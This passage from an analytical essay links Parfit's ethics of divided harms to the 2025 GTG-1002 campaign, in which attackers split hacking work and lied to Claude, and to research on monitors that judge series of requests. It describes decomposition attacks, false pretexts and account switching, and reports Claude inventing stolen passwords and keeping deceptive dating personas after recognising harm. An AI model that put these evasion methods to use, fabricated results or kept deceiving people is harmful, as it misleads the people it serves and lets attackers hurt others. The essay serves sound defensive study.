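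In the 1988 draft, Parfit separates what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. Only the second can guide a decision. He imagines ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft, and closing the second saves all ten if they are in the other. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Each of the first two saves five on average, so the rescuer should close the third, even though he knows that closing one of the others would save all ten.

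The robot that adds the liquid makes a similar choice when it decides whether to ask what is in the bottle. Most of the time the liquid is harmless and the question wastes a cook's time, but if the risk is high enough, it may be worth asking. Parfit judges agents by what they have reason to believe, and an unreasonable belief is no excuse. A robot that ignored how suspicious an order to forget was might therefore be at fault, even though it sincerely thought the liquid was safe.

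Spiekermann argues that people can act wrongly by ignoring the risk that their act will cause harm together with other acts. This covers someone who suspects that others are involved but cannot see what they are doing. It applies much less well to the robot with the tray, because almost any act could combine with some unknown act to hurt somebody, and a robot that stopped for that reason would never serve anything.

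People who oversee many robots are in a different position from any single robot. One mistake Parfit criticizes is ignoring tiny chances that come up repeatedly. If each of the many parts in many nuclear reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, an engineer who ignored such chances would soon have a catastrophe. In the invented figures for the milk, the serving robot also saw a risk of one in a million. If that were the true rate and Solaria's twenty thousand people each drank three glasses a day, somebody would drink poison about every 17 days. It would therefore be unreasonable for the makers to leave things as they were, even though each robot could reasonably carry its glass to the table.

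The man who gives the robots their orders cannot use the torturers' excuse. He is closer to a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned one switch a thousand times and could hardly defend himself by saying that no single turn hurt. He planned both steps in the poisoning, and a court would treat both as his acts.

Someone else who discovers the plan can prevent the murder by stopping either robot, so he has as strong a reason to act as one of Parfit's four rescuers. A torturer with a bad conscience can do much less alone. Parfit says that a person in a group that could do better should ask whether he can persuade the others, and should do so if he can. If the torturer stays at home, he spares each victim one of the thousand turns, but if he persuades half the workforce to stay at home, he spares each victim five hundred.

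## The 2025 espionage campaign that used an AI model for small tasks

The man in Baley's example divides his plan into two steps and gives each to a different robot. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had given a much longer series of steps to a single AI model, its own Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. They targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

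Some news reports got the result wrong. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated it by putting the number of breached organizations at thirty or more, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* understated it by saying that Anthropic had reported preventing the attack.

The attackers gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and lied about their purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, according to a shorter summary Anthropic published under the same title.

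Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and says it did so because the attack was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

The estimate of 80 to 90 percent fits the two examples with timings in Anthropic's report. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was at most about 14 percent. But these figures leave out the work of building the system that ran the attack. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Robots likewise did all the work of poisoning Gruer if the human preparation is left out.

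The operators also had to check Claude's output, because it often overstated findings and sometimes included made-up ones, such as stolen passwords that did not work. The murderer Baley describes does not have this problem, because a robot that agrees to add a liquid to a glass can be relied on to do it.

### One model in place of two robots

Leebig needed a second robot for the arrow because a robot that had poisoned it would not have handed it to a child. The hackers could use the same model throughout. They ran Claude in many separate sessions, while software of their own kept track of the attack and carried results from one session to the next. A session that receives no record of the others starts out as ignorant as a robot that has obeyed an order to forget. (Whether an AI model believes anything is disputed, but the comparison only requires that some sessions had less information than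 others.)

It is unclear how much information each session had. Anthropic says that Claude worked without access to the broader malicious context, but also that it kept its place in operations lasting several days and documented every phase of the attack so that other people could take over. Both accounts can be true if most sessions saw only a fragment of the operation. But any session that wrote or read the full record had far more information than the robot with the tray. If it carried on anyway, the division of the work cannot explain why, and the lie must have mattered more.

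Some of the tasks are also hard to see as innocent. For instance, Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. That looks suspicious even to someone who knows nothing else about the operation, unless they have already accepted a story that explains it.

The hackers' requests all went to Anthropic, so one company could in principle put the pieces together. Leebig did not face this risk, because nobody on Solaria kept a record of what all the robots had done. The way Anthropic caught the group suggests that such a record helped, since the hackers' false account worked for single tasks but failed over a long series of them. However, "sustained" might refer mainly to the volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. In that case, Anthropic could have noticed the group without connecting the tasks.

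### Separating the split from the lie

Anthropic gives both the division of the work and the lie as reasons Claude took part. The full report calls the lie "the key", but also explains that dividing the attack hid its purpose. The summary lists both without ranking them. Neither gives results for attempts that used only one of the two, or reports how many requests Claude refused.

To separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of lying about its purpose, somebody would have to test the same jobs in four ways. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful jobs, Claude completes 5 when a user openly asks for the whole job, 20 when the user divides it and keeps quiet about the purpose, 30 when the user asks for the whole job but lies about the purpose, and 90 when the user divides it and lies. In this invented example, dividing the work gains 15 jobs for a user who doesn't lie and 60 for one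 who does, so there may be no single answer to how much division helps. The GTG-1002 report covers only the last of the four conditions, and nobody could work out the other three results from it.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that a lie can work even when the task is not divided. Google described a user whose request its Gemini model had declined to answer in detail. The user then gave a false reason for the request, and the model helped. The user kept up the same story for several weeks, in support of phishing among other things. But those weeks involved many requests, which may have been parts of a divided task, so only the first exchange clearly shows the lie working on an undivided request.

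The hackers would probably have divided the work even if Claude had been willing to help with all of it. Large jobs are easier to manage in pieces, and several copies of a model can work on the pieces at once. The division is therefore weak evidence that its purpose was to deceive Claude. In Baley's example, the second robot is needed only for the deception, since one robot could easily pour the liquid and carry the glass.

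### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers quickly complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that investigators usually publish, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of the computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organizations can look for such traces to find out whether the same campaign has hit them. Beaumont also thought the methods were ordinary and that defenders could already detect them.

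Others were harsher. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and heise online quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a marketing stunt. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, a security company co-founder, wanted to see logs and doubted that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

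Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, because some defenders could use the information, but it does not help anyone else judge whether the report is accurate. Klein largely agreed with the skeptics about autonomy. He said the operation was "not fully automatic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten people without the model.

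Anthropic has an interest in the story, since it sells the model and argues in the report that defenders need such models too. But it also admitted that its safeguards had let a foreign intelligence operation through, which a company would be unlikely to invent to promote its product. The day after publication, it corrected its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

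The evidence about who was responsible is also mostly private. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, and many people who are not spies keep similar ones, so the case depends mainly on the overlaps, which outsiders cannot examine.

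Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Anthropic's later reports make the choice look less strange, because they describe many other state-linked users, several of them Chinese, who took the same risk. The hackers may have chosen the model simply because it was convenient.

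Indicators of compromise, such as computer addresses, would help settle whether the attacks happened and who carried them out, but they would not show why Claude cooperated. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for evidence that would come closer to showing this, including the prompts, the failures, and how often people had to step in. A list of the requests Claude refused, with what the hackers tried next, would be more useful than computer addresses for telling whether Claude cooperated because the hackers lied to it or because they split the work into small tasks.

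### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators for many of them, and WDBO noted that it contains snippets of malicious code and prompts. In four of the cases, each piece of the work looked ordinary on its own.

| Case | What the users were doing | What kept the purpose out of sight | How Claude and its safeguards responded |
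|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-30006, Iran | Building software to spy on Iranians | Smaller, harmless-looking tasks in later sessions | Refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but were less consistent after the split |
| GTG-87001, Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hidden goals, and work spread over many sessions | Blocked many requests, but not all |
| GTG-27006, Russia | Buying goods for government and defense customers despite trade controls | Routine-looking quotes, tenders and supplier searches | Helped to find suppliers and to draft tender documents and emails asking for quotes |
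| GTG-15001, China | Running dating apps on which AI posed as people | Instructions that looked like those of an ordinary companion service | Stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled |

The Yemeni case is the most similar to GTG-1002. Anthropic says that the group split its work so that no single session revealed its full intent, and that it also hid the software's purpose. The group fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Because the group used both methods, this case, like GTG-1002, doesn't separate their effects.

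The Iranian case is the closest to a comparison, because the same user made both openly malicious requests and divided ones, and did better with the divided ones. But the harmless-looking fragments also concealed the user's purpose, so a single large request that concealed it might have worked just as well. Anthropic also does not give a refusal rate for the fragments or say how many requests the "nine out of ten" figure is based on.

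In another Iranian case, Claude likewise refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped build the software for doing it. The difficulty is again that a request for a piece of software may not mention the people it will be used against.

Users sometimes obtained harmful help without splitting the task into steps. Claude refused to produce a report for a user whom Anthropic links to a Chinese police academy, then complied when the user asked in a different way. The report named ten private citizens as targets for police "control", and Anthropic says that a single prompt was enough to assign people to categories of enforcement. Claude might therefore have complied in some of the other cases even if the users had not divided their tasks.

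The Russian buyer hid less from Claude than from his suppliers. Anthropic describes each of his requests as mundane, yet he also used Claude to write briefings for his director that openly presented the scheme as a way around European trade controls. The briefings alone were enough to reveal the scheme, although the requests for price quotes looked harmless on their own. The emails to suppliers left out who the real customers were, so any honest suppliers were better examples of unwitting instruments than Claude was.

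Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personalities on the dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation deceived somebody by itself, so the harm wasn't divided in the strict sense. As with Leebig's warship, one false picture of the situation was enough. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, so ignorance cannot explain those exchanges.

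Anthropic also says that GTG-1002's use of AI to run an attack from start to finish has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This is different from hiding the attack from the AI. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, had a lead copy of Claude divide jobs among many others, and the Yemeni group assigned coding, research and code review to three separate copies. Any software team might organize itself like this. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration, or how well users coordinate their work, now distinguishes the most dangerous ones more than technical skill does. That finding would hold even if none of them had anything to hide from the model.

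The 2026 cases therefore confirm that people divide harmful work to get it past an AI model's safeguards and that this sometimes succeeds, but they do not show how often. Anthropic chose them as notable rather than typical, and they could not include a plan divided so well that nobody noticed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a month before the GTG-1002 report, offers some support. It put a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. However, an ambiguous request is not necessarily part of a divided plan.

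Anthropic compares the campaign to Biopreparat, a Soviet program that developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only when they were promoted into an inner circle. Like the Claude sessions, these scientists each had a plausible task and a false account of its purpose, which allowed the program to run for years.

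Users can also divide a job among companies. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for the human staff, and another model for the pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people running an operation may use different AI models at different points. Each company then sees only its own part of the work, like the three banks that each take a $9,000 deposit.

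## Safeguards that judge a series of requests

A company that runs an AI model can recognize more of a divided job when its safeguards check more requests together. It can judge a request alone or alongside the rest of the conversation, everything else the account has sent, or requests from other accounts that seem connected.

| Level | What the safeguard sees | What it misses | Needless refusals | Privacy |
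|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | One request | All other requests | Many, if it refuses things that harmless users also want | Needs no record |
| Conversation | Both sides of one conversation | Other conversations | Fewer, since context can also clear a user | Needs the text only while the conversation lasts |
| Account | Everything one account has sent | The same person's other accounts | Unrelated old requests can look like a plan | Needs a long record of one person's questions |
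| Linked accounts | Similar requests from many accounts | Links that users hide, and other companies' models | Strangers with similar questions can look like a team | Compares the questions of many people who have done nothing wrong |

A safeguard with memory judges each request together with a record of earlier ones. The record can cover one conversation, one account or many accounts. A longer record gives more protection but also intrudes more on users' privacy.

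### What one request gives away

People can get past a check on single requests by asking for pieces that each look ordinary and combining the answers themselves. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how hard such pieces are to recognize. They took exam-style questions that leading models answer and more dangerous ones that the models refuse, and had a small model break both kinds into simpler questions. A detector then had to tell which kind each simpler question came from.

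Given one piece of each kind, the detector rated the dangerous one as more suspicious 60 percent of the time, while guessing would have scored 50 percent. It scored 71 percent on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into answering. Training the detector on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 76 percent for the pieces and 89 percent for the jailbreaks.

More training might help, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity. Harmless users ask for the same pieces. A request is dangerous when somebody will combine the answer with other answers, and the request does not contain that information. The general proof about single-act rules therefore applies.

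The researchers tested the argument on 91 harmful programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Five of the eight scoring methods they tried recognized requests for these pieces well, ranking them above ordinary requests at least 97 percent of the time.

Several methods could also identify what a request was for, but could not distinguish the attacker's requests from harmless requests for the same piece. Their scores were almost perfect at first because the harmless requests all contained the same 162-character opening, left over from how the researchers had produced them. When the researchers deleted it, the scores fell to between 49 and 54 percent.

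The argument is weaker for a piece that hardly anyone wants for a harmless reason. Refusing such a piece does little harm, and checking requests one at a time can be enough.

### Reading the whole conversation

Anthropic screens Claude's traffic with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content. An earlier version judged the user's input and the model's output separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input that led to it. Human testers trying to jailbreak the system found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

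Because the combined classifier takes more computing power, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lighter check that comes first. It reads signals from inside the model as it works and passes only suspicious exchanges to the combined classifier. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1 percent to the computing power required and refuses much less often than its predecessor. The drop in refusals is plausible, because a question that looks alarming alone may be clearly harmless when read with the earlier ones.

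These results concern jailbreaks, and the arrangement may suit divided work less well. If every exchange looks innocent, the first check is unlikely to pass any of them on. Within a single conversation, though, the text the model reads still includes the earlier pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor reading one conversation at a time could catch nearly every harmful job that stayed within one conversation, with false alarms in 5 percent of sessions. For a popular service, that rate would mean many needless refusals.

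A user can escape this kind of safeguard by opening a new conversation.

### One account's record

A company can avoid this by keeping a record of each account's requests. The simplest version keeps only the most recent ones, but a busy user's new requests soon replace the older ones. The kitchen log on Solaria would have the same problem if it had room for only thirty entries.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept up to thirty of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they were. With each new request, a model read the list and judged whether the user was harmful. They tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. The larger of the two models improved from 71 to 86 percent on the same kind of paired comparison, while the smaller one, which had special training, improved only from 76 to 79 percent. A record seems to help most when the model reading it can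 work out how the requests fit together.

The safeguard still raised far too many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases, between 81 and 87 percent of its flags were wrong, depending on how rare harmful requests were. The detector that judged single requests did about as badly when one request in ten was harmful, but when only one in a hundred was, more than 98 percent of its flags were wrong, compared with 87 percent for the safeguard that used the record.

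They also report results for one harmful request in 4,000, which are hard to interpret. At that rate, a history of 400 requests would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no harmful ones, leaving the safeguard nothing to find.

A false alarm also does more harm when a safeguard judges a series of requests, because the proposed safeguard refuses everything the user asks afterwards. If each request were judged separately, a cook who was wrongly refused an answer about a sauce could still ask another question instead of losing the account.

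Looking for the most suspicious requests doesn't work if none of them is suspicious. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for earlier requests that seem to serve the same purpose as the new one. Ordinary search tools do this poorly because they look for similar subjects. Someone building a robot might ask about batteries one day and motors the next, and the two questions have little in common apart from their purpose.

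The researchers therefore trained a small model to match requests that came from the same task, using both harmless and harmful tasks. When a new request arrives, this model finds the closest matches among the stored requests, and another model judges the whole group. When the requests were rewritten, the matching model ranked 65 percent of the related ones in its top ten, compared with 59 percent for the best competing model, which was more than 25 times its size.

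A medium-sized judge detected 52 percent of the harmful requests when it read one match from the search and 74 percent when it read five. With five matches, about 91 percent of the requests it flagged were harmful. When the researchers gave it five requests that they knew belonged to the same task, it detected 77 percent, so a better search would have helped this judge only slightly.

A judge with a 91 percent success rate in a test can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags in real use, because few users are planning anything harmful. If half the requests in the test belonged to harmful tasks, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, on a service where only 1 request in 1,000 belonged to a harmful task, about 99 percent of the flagged requests would be harmless.

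Liao and colleagues also hid their test requests among 50,000 real ones from a public collection of chats. The closest match came from the right task 96 percent of the time, but this fell to 77 percent after they added requests that looked similar but belonged to other tasks. In the hardest version of the test, the closest match was right for 51 to 62 percent of the harmful requests across the five matching models, compared with 88 to 96 percent of the harmless ones.

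Wrong matches can also hurt innocent users, since the judge may mistake unrelated old questions for parts of a plan. To find any matches, the company has to store and search everybody's questions. Liao and colleagues leave it to others to settle consent, how long to keep the records, and who may read them. They present the method as an aid to monitoring rather than a finished defense.

### Linking accounts

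Someone who opens three accounts has three separate records, so a company may want to compare accounts. Anthropic, for example, can do this after the event with a tool called Clio, which groups excerpts from millions of conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues noted that Clio's developers had published no measurements of how well it reveals such abuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that looks for new kinds of misuse and enforces the company's rules in real time.

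Regrouping every past conversation whenever a request arrives would be too slow to stop a job in progress. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed a faster monitor that works in four steps.

1. A standard monitor rates how suspicious the new request is.
2. The system adds the request to a group of similar ones, which may come from many accounts.
3. If the request looks suspicious enough, or moderately suspicious ones have built up in the group, the system collects the most suspicious.
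4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

Most requests never reach the language model, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no delay. The researchers compared this design with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. For the comparison, they hid harmful jobs among ten or a hundred times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | What the monitor reads | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless conversations refused |
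|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Similar requests across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Similar requests across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

A job counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, even a late one. Comparing accounts clearly helped the monitor catch more jobs, and catch them earlier. But it still missed a third of the harmful jobs, and it refused 1.5 percent of harmless conversations, or about 15,000 in every million. The advantage of comparing accounts also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service may have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

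The harmless conversations in this test were ordinary coding and web tasks. Many had little in common with the harmful jobs, so the monitor could do well partly by recognizing the subject. Sun and colleagues set a harder test by including harmless users who want exactly the same pieces as the attacker.

Three accounts that each ask for one piece of a harmful plan may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests and their timing are the same either way, an AI company cannot distinguish the two cases by analyzing its records, so it has to treat them alike. The kitchen log on Solaria avoided this problem because both robots handled the same glass, whereas an AI company cannot follow its answers to wherever somebody combines them.

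The researchers calculated the best any safeguard could do in this position, even if it knew exactly which piece each request would supply. If an attacker gets only one try at each piece and nothing distinguishes his accounts from anyone else's, the best possible protection rises in direct proportion to the number of needless refusals. If stopping every plan for certain would take 100 needless refusals, a company willing to make 25 can guarantee no more than a 25 percent chance of stopping any given plan. Refusing a random half of the orders to add a liquid to milk involved the same trade-off.

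Their experiments show how much a safeguard's effectiveness depends on the information it has. The figures below are for attackers who get one try at each piece and can use a new account whenever they like.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same pieces that it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| The best practical method within the limits on refusals | 98% | 0.6% |
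| Knows what each request supplies and adds up all accounts together | 0% | 22% |
| Knows what each request supplies and adds up each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| Knows who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The limits allowed a method to refuse at most 1 percent of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies tested, including doing nothing, gave useful protection within these limits. Adding up requests separately for each account misses an attacker who switches accounts, while adding them up across all accounts treats unrelated users as if they were working together.

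Whether a safeguard is usable depends on how the harmless requests are grouped into accounts. If they come from familiar accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, the company can be wary of new accounts. In one calculation, stopping every plan in that case meant refusing 0.8 percent of the harmless requests for the same pieces. When the same harmless requests came from users who each had a new account, it meant refusing 17.5 percent.

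Familiar accounts stop helping if the attacker can keep trying. When needless refusals were held to 1 percent, the attacker's chance of success was zero with one try at each piece, 37 percent with two tries and 92 percent with sixteen. The attacker learns from each refusal what does not work, but the company cannot tell whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a legitimate customer.

This is a strong argument against expecting a better classifier to solve the problem, but the researchers did not measure a real service. Their tasks were artificial, and they chose how to group the harmless users because public data does not show how real users are grouped. A company could use its own traffic to check how many lawful users arrive on new accounts.

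The study is also weak evidence against the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built. Their monitor checks both the user's requests and the model's actions, but the study tested an adapted version that checked only requests. That version blocked nothing at the setting the researchers used.

### A policy for everyone who might ask

Claude usually has none of these records when it answers, only the conversation and any instructions from the business using it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, recommends that Claude consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. This method needs no record, and Anthropic gives divided tasks as one reason to use it.

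Anthropic wants Claude to withhold serious help with weapons that could kill many people, even if the user probably has a legitimate purpose such as vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high.

Whether a model should answer a question depends on how much harm a rare misuse would do, as well as on whether the typical user is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask the same question. The answer is worth 1 point to each of 999 of them, and the last person needs it to complete a harmful plan. Answering everybody is better than refusing everybody if the plan would do 500 points of harm, but worse if it would do a million. A model that answered whenever the user was probably honest would answer in both cases.

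The policy is still a single-act rule. Under it, the model gives the same reply to the same message in the same setting, whatever the sender asked for before, so it cannot answer the 999 senders and refuse the one. The policy does help by making the model take into account a small chance of great harm, which Parfit's careless engineer ignored.

Without a record, Claude can still infer what an answer could be used for and roughly how many people are likely to want it for a good reason. It can also consider the setting. Anthropic wants Claude to share sensitive medical information more readily if a business has explained that its users work in intensive care. But Claude cannot tell whether the same person has already collected the other pieces, and it can only guess how many of the 1,000 are malicious. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the plan would have to be about ten times as harmful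 to justify a refusal.

A company's records could improve that guess without Claude knowing anything about the person asking. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, and that it may give Claude more specific guidelines as a result. If a kind of question kept appearing in confirmed cases of misuse, the company could tell Claude to be more careful with it. The method would still miss plans that nobody had detected, and somebody would have to read users' conversations to find the patterns.

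According to Sun and colleagues' analysis, a persistent attacker will eventually get everything he needs unless the service refuses at least one necessary piece every time, however he words the request. A model that follows a fixed policy can do this, provided it recognizes the piece. It would make sense to refuse the piece with the fewest harmless uses, but even that choice led to the refusal of 17.5 percent of harmless requests in their data. Refusing that many may be justified to prevent mass killing, but hardly to prevent petty fraud.

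The constitution also warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, and against calling a request harmful because of its superficial features. The two concerns are compatible, but choosing between them depends on numbers that Claude does not have. For most pieces of most plans, the harmless users will outweigh the rest, so Claude should answer.

### Verified access and its price

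Sun and colleagues conclude that protecting against persistent attackers requires information from outside the requests, such as reliable evidence of who is behind each account. If a company knew that three accounts belonged to one person, it could judge the requests from all three together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that AI companies might draw on the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

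Making new accounts expensive would help even if the checks were imperfect. An attacker who needed sixty accounts at $50 each would have to spend $3,000. That would deter a bored teenager, though not a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002.

Verification would help some lawful users, such as researchers with good reasons for their questions, who would otherwise be refused along with everyone else. In the invented example, a policy for 1,000 anonymous people has to allow for one malicious person among them. If only 1 in 100,000 verified laboratory workers were malicious, the company could answer questions from them that it would have to refuse from the general public.

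But an identity check confirms who someone is and can't show what they will do with an answer. The investigators who seized restaurant owners' money knew whose money it was and still misjudged many of the owners. Two people with verified accounts can share their answers, and an attacker can borrow a friend's account or ask the friend to submit the question. He can also take some questions to another company, or run a weaker model on his own computer, where no company keeps a record.

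The strongest objection to verified accounts is their effect on users who aren't malicious. If 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, the other 999 have to identify themselves too. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a verified account links those questions to a legal name. Even a careful company can have its records stolen or be forced to hand them to a government. Anthropic's reports describe state-linked users who tried to use Claude to spy on private citizens, and such people would find these records valuable. Other users would lose access because they lack the right documents or have good reason not to give their name.

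The case for verifying identities is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous subjects than for a whole service. A company could let people ask about recipes and homework anonymously, and check identities only when an answer could help someone do great harm. It would still have to list the dangerous subjects, and the innocent steps of a harmful plan are hard to list because they look like ordinary requests.

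Sun and colleagues also mention credentials designed to protect privacy. In principle, such a credential could let someone prove that they have only one account without revealing their name. The company could then keep one record per person without learning from the credential who that person was. The person's questions might still identify them. Someone who asks about a rare disease, the only school in a small town and a particular lawsuit has probably revealed who they are.
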